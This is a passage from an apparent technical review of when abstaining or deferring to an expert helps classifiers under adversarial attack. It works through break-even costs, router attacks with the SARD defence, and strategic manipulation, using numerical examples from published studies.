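Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that this kind of tradeoff does not depend on how a designer chooses where to abstain. They take a classifier with two classes and fixed decision boundaries, and add a region in which it abstains. They then define two measures:

nominal error = share of unaltered inputs that the system mislabels or rejects

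adversarial error = share of altered inputs that the system mislabels and accepts

Enlarging the region where the classifier abstains raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. Suppose the added area contains 3% of unaltered inputs, all of which the classifier would have labelled correctly, and 8% of altered inputs, all of which it would have mislabelled. The nominal error then rises by three percentage points and the adversarial error falls by eight. The proof is the same calculation for an arbitrary area. If the added area contained no unaltered inputs, the nominal error would stay the same, so the tradeoff is strict only where the two kinds of input overlap.

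The theorem compares a region only with a larger one that contains it. A region in a different place may have lower errors of both kinds. The theorem also assumes fixed decision boundaries, so a designer might still lower both errors by training a better classifier.

Like Laidlaw and Feizi, Al Makdah and colleagues assign no loss to rejecting altered inputs, so their adversarial error does not count forced abstention. Suppose the added area contains the 8% of altered inputs that the classifier would have labelled wrongly and another 10% that it would have labelled correctly, and an abstention carries half the loss of a wrong answer. Without the added area, these inputs contribute 0.08 to the average loss under attack, but with it the system rejects all 18% and they contribute 0.09. The added area therefore lowers the adversarial error by eight percentage points while letting the attacker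 do more harm.

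## Whether a reject option enlarges the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can make it fail. The case for a reject option is that it removes some of them. *When Not to Classify* (2017) argues that rejecting an attacked input is sometimes the decision with the least serious consequences, because it can trigger a cautious action or reveal less to an attacker who queries the classifier to copy it.

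An attacker may want the classifier to reject an input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, so a person has to adjust the speed.

### Adding rejection to a fixed classifier

If a classifier that always answers gains a rule for rejecting some inputs, it still gives the same labels to the inputs it accepts. The attacker has the same budget with or without the rule.

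Suppose an attacker can make a classifier mislabel an input x by changing it to x′. With a reject option added, the classifier either accepts x′ and gives the same wrong label, or rejects it. Neither is a correct answer, so adding a reject option cannot reduce the number of inputs for which an attacker can prevent a correct answer.

Adding a reject option cannot increase the number of inputs that an attacker can get accepted and mislabeled. If the attacker can change x to an x′ that the system with the reject option accepts and mislabels, the original classifier gives x′ the same wrong label, so the attacker could already cause this error.

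Let a₀ be the share of inputs open to error without rejection, a₁ the share open to an accepted error with it, and r the share open to either a rejection or an accepted error. Then, for any classifier, rejection rule and budget,

a₁ ≤ a₀ ≤ r.

The table shows 100 inputs with a₀ = 0.5, a₁ = 0.3 and r = 0.9.

| Number of inputs | Worst outcome without rejection | Worst outcome with rejection |
|---|---|---|
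| 30 | wrong answer | accepted error |
| 20 | wrong answer | rejection |
| 40 | correct answer | rejection |
| 10 | correct answer | correct answer |

Adding a reject option reduces the number of targets from 50 to 30 for an attacker who wants wrong answers, but raises it from 50 to 90 for one who wants to prevent correct answers. It also creates at least 60 targets for an attacker who wants rejections, who previously had none. The budgets in the linear model follow the same pattern for a single input.

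### The break-even cost

To decide whether the exchange is worthwhile, an operator has to compare the cost of a rejection with that of an error. Let an error cost 1 and a forced rejection cost c, where c is between 0 and 1. If the attacker causes the costlier available failure on every input, the average losses are:

without rejection: a₀

with rejection: a₁ + c(r − a₁)

The reject option lowers the loss when

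c < (a₀ − a₁) / (r − a₁).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.6, or one third. If each rejection adds a loss of 0.2, the reject option lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.42. If each rejection adds a loss of 0.5, the average loss rises to 0.60.

The break-even cost equals the share of forced rejections that replace a wrong answer. In the example, the attacker forces 60 rejections, 20 of which replace wrong answers and 40 correct ones. Each of the 20 saves 1 − c, and each of the 40 adds c.

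The formula assumes that the attacker attacks every input, always finds a failure if one exists, and prefers an error to a rejection because an error causes a greater loss. Real attackers may have narrower aims. Suppose the system rejects no unaltered inputs and the attacker alters only inputs that can become accepted errors. The loss then falls from 0.50 to 0.30, regardless of the loss assigned to a rejection. But if the attacker wants only rejections, the reject option gives them a new way to do harm.

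The formula also assumes that every rejection costs the same and that the classifier itself does not change.

### Training the classifier and the reject option together

ATRO uses the same worst-case loss as the break-even calculation, but Kato and colleagues train the classifier and a separate rejection function together. To simplify training, they add the worst loss from wrong answers to the worst loss from rejections. This sum overstates the attacker's power because it allows a different perturbation for each failure on the same input.

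Retraining can move the decision boundaries, so a₀ no longer has to lie between a₁ and r. Suppose the old classifier had an a₀ of 0.50, and joint training reduces a₁ to 0.20 and r to 0.45. The new system's loss is 0.20 + 0.25c, which is below 0.50 for every c up to 1. If retraining instead raised a₁ above 0.50, the new system would be worse whatever the value of c.

Part of the improvement may come from a better classifier rather than from the reject option. Forcing the retrained system to guess a label whenever it would have rejected separates the two effects. An attacker can make this version wrong on at most 45% of inputs, because it classifies the other 55% correctly after every permitted change. The retrained classifier would therefore have outperformed the old one even without rejecting anything.

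It is fairer to compare the retrained system with a version of itself that guesses instead of rejecting, and the original ordering holds again in that comparison. If the guessing version is open to error on 30% of inputs, the break-even rejection penalty is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. Joint training can produce a better system, but an always-answering classifier will do at least as well if the penalty for rejection is high enough.

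### When a rejected input goes to an expert

Many systems pass rejected inputs to someone else. In learning to defer, a router sends each input either to a main model or to one of several experts, who may be people or other models. The router is designed to minimize a loss that includes both mistakes and consultation fees. An attacker who controls the router can choose who makes the decision.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, introduced two attacks on systems whose model and experts are already trained, so that only the router is still learning. The untargeted attack sends an input to an agent, meaning the model or an expert, that will handle it badly. If pⱼ is the probability that the router gives to agent j, the attacker maximises

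Σⱼ τⱼ · (−log pⱼ),

where τⱼ is the total cost of all the agents except j. Suppose the main model would be right and three experts would be wrong. Ignoring fees, τ is 3 for the model and 2 for each expert. The sum becomes large when the router is almost certain of one agent, because the other probabilities approach zero. It is largest when that agent has the smallest weight, so the attack pushes the input towards an expert who will get it wrong. To calculate the weights, the attacker has to know which agents would be right.

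The targeted attack makes the router more likely to choose a particular agent. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues imagine a specialist doctor or an outside company that receives a fee for each query. An accomplice alters inputs so that the router sends more of them to this expert, and the two share the extra income, which they earn even if every answer is correct.

The defence, SARD, trains the router to keep its preferences stable. For each agent j, the training loss includes

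−log pⱼ(x) + ν · max ‖Δⱼ(x′) − Δⱼ(x)‖₂,

where Δⱼ lists the gaps between agent j's score and the others' scores, ν is a weight, and the maximum covers every permitted x′. The first term teaches the router to choose well on clean inputs. The second penalises the largest change that an attacker can cause in the gaps. SARD weights these losses by τⱼ and adds them up.

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts, who knew 58, 47 and 5 of the hundred classes. They were right 94% of the time on classes they knew and guessed on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

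| Attack | Chosen agent's own accuracy | Standard router | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| Untargeted | | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| Towards the main model | 61.0 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| Towards expert 1 | 53.9 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| Towards expert 3 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 64.8 |

Under most of the targeted attacks, the standard system was about as accurate as the attacker's chosen agent alone, which suggests that the attacker redirected nearly every image to that agent. With SARD, accuracy stayed above 62% whichever agent the attacker chose.

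The main model was 61.0% accurate by itself. Adding experts and a router raised accuracy to 72.8% on clean images but also let an attacker reduce it to 17.2%. This comparison favours the main model, because the experiment assumes that perturbations change the router's choice but not the agents' answers. That is reasonable for a human expert, but an attacker could also change the answers of an undefended neural network. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues concentrate on the router because operators can defend the agents in advance.

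The untargeted attack also fell short of the worst case. It only has to send each image to an agent that gets it wrong, and expert 3 was wrong on 94.2% of them, so perfect misrouting would leave an accuracy of at most 5.8%. A stronger attack might therefore bring SARD below 49.8% too. The paper proves that minimising a closely related loss leads to the best router for its worst-case objective, but the proof does not certify that any particular input will reach the right agent.

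SARD also runs a separate 40-step search for each of the four agents during training, so one pass through the training data takes about 161 times as much computation as usual. SARD was trained for 1,500 passes and the standard router for 500.

SARD gave up less in a test of object detection, which scores how well a system finds and labels objects. The untargeted attack lowered SARD's score from 43.9 on clean images to 39.0, and the standard router's from 44.4 to 9.7. The main model scored 39.5 by itself, so the attack removed the benefit of SARD's experts but did little further damage.

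*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn to classify and defer at the same time. One network has an output for each class and each expert, and the system either predicts a class or defers to an expert, depending on which output is largest. A single perturbation can therefore change either the label or the decision to defer. The paper lists unnecessary deferral, a forced abstention that sends the input to an expert, among the possible harms.

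With a budget of 8/255, the untargeted attack lowered a standard system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.67% to 27.47%. A system with the proposed defence, which extends SARD's stability penalty to the class outputs, had 75.60% accuracy on clean images and 52.00% under attack. On DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images, the standard system's accuracy fell from 83.39% to 30.82%, and the defended system's fell from 81.80% to 71.12%.

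These accuracies do not measure how often the attacker forced an unnecessary deferral. If an easy image goes to an expert who labels it correctly, accuracy stays the same, although the operator has paid for a consultation. The targeted tests do not isolate deferral either, because the attacker's goal was chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, only 3 of the 13 possible goals were experts, and the rest were classes.

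### People who alter their own data

The strongest case for abstention as a deterrent comes from strategic classification, which studies people who change their data to get a favourable decision. A job applicant might lie on a résumé, for example, or a programmer might disguise malware. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models a decision maker who announces a classifier and an abstention rule before people decide what to report. Changing the data takes resources but does not change a person's true label. People want approval, and an abstention is worth no more to them than a refusal.

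In the paper's main example, true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people with positive scores are qualified. The classifier approves reported scores of 0 or more. The decision maker can also abstain on scores between −T and T. Approval gives a person a utility of 1, and changing their score by d reduces it by γd², so nobody changes a score by more than K = 1/√γ.

Suppose K is 1. Without abstention, every unqualified person with a score between −1 and 0 reports 0 and gets approved. They make up a quarter of the population, so the decision maker's loss is 0.25. If the decision maker can abstain and each abstention adds 0.2 to the loss, the best T is 1. Approval then requires a score of 1, which no unqualified person finds worth reaching. The decision maker abstains on the people between −1 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.05.

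The qualified people between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to avoid an abstention. They make up the same share of the population, a quarter, as the unqualified people who exaggerated before, and they move the same average distance. Abstention here shifts all of the manipulation from unqualified people to qualified ones without reducing the total. The decision maker's loss does not include this burden.

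The deterrent weakens as manipulation gets easier. The table keeps the penalty for abstention at 0.2 and uses the best threshold in each row. Manipulation is the distance that unqualified people move their scores, averaged over the whole population.

| Largest worthwhile change, K | Loss without abstention | Loss with abstention | Manipulation without abstention | Manipulation with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
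| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 |

At K = 3, abstention halves the number of unqualified people who manipulate, but those who manipulate move an average of 2.5 units instead of 1. At K = 5, everyone can reach any threshold, so abstention does not reduce the loss and may lead people to exaggerate more. Simulations with noisy labels gave a similar result. Abstention helped most when manipulation was moderately difficult. It did almost nothing when manipulation was very easy, and there was little harm to prevent when it was very difficult.

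Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that the best abstention rule never increases the decision maker's loss, whatever an abstention costs. Never abstaining is one of the available rules, so the best rule must do at least as well. A particular reject option can still be harmful, as the break-even formula can show. The guarantee requires the decision maker to know the cost of abstention and predict how people will respond. A designer who underestimates either could choose a rule that is worse than always answering.

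### Testing whether abstaining is safe

Al Makdah and colleagues observe that abstaining can be better than a wrong decision but worse than a correct one. Whether abstaining is safe under attack therefore depends on whether it usually replaces wrong decisions or correct ones. We can estimate this for two datasets from Chen and colleagues' results for CPR, which adds rejection to an existing classifier. The estimate uses robust error with detection for a₁, and the shares are in per cent.

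| Dataset and budget | a₀ | a₁ | r | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.3 | 42.9 | 54.1 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 99.6 | 0.07 |

On CIFAR-10, about three quarters of the forced rejections replaced answers that the attacker could have made wrong, so the reject option is worthwhile unless a rejection is nearly as harmful as an error. On MNIST, about 93% replaced correct answers, so the option is worthwhile only if a rejection does less than 7% as much harm as an error. These values are approximate. The figures for a₁ also count rejected clean images, which makes the break-even level of harm look too low, while any possible rejections that the attacks missed would make it look too high.

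The same reject option can therefore be safe on one task and harmful on another. The choice of method also matters, since an attacker could make CCAT reject almost any digit with a tiny change to the input.

A rejection may also cost more during an attack than in ordinary use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems with a limited number of experts, where the cost of passing on another case depends on how busy they are. In the 100-input example, suppose staff can review 40 rejected cases at a cost of 0.2 each, and each remaining rejected case goes unanswered at a cost of 1. The 60 forced rejections then cost 28 and the 30 accepted errors cost 30, for a total of 58, compared with 50 for always answering. An operator who set c at 0.2 based on quiet days would wrongly expect the reject option to help.

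The deterrent effect in strategic classification also depends on people gaining nothing from an abstention. A fraudster whose case waits for human review may benefit from the delay. In the example with K = 1 and T = 1, suppose an undecided case is worth a quarter as much as an approval. Unqualified people with scores between −1.5 and −1 would then raise their scores just enough to avoid a refusal. A few qualified people with scores near 0 would also accept an abstention instead of exaggerating. The decision maker would abstain on about 41% of people instead of 25%, and the loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.08. That is still well below the 0.25 loss from always answering, but the rule would now encourage some otherwise honest people to manipulate their data.
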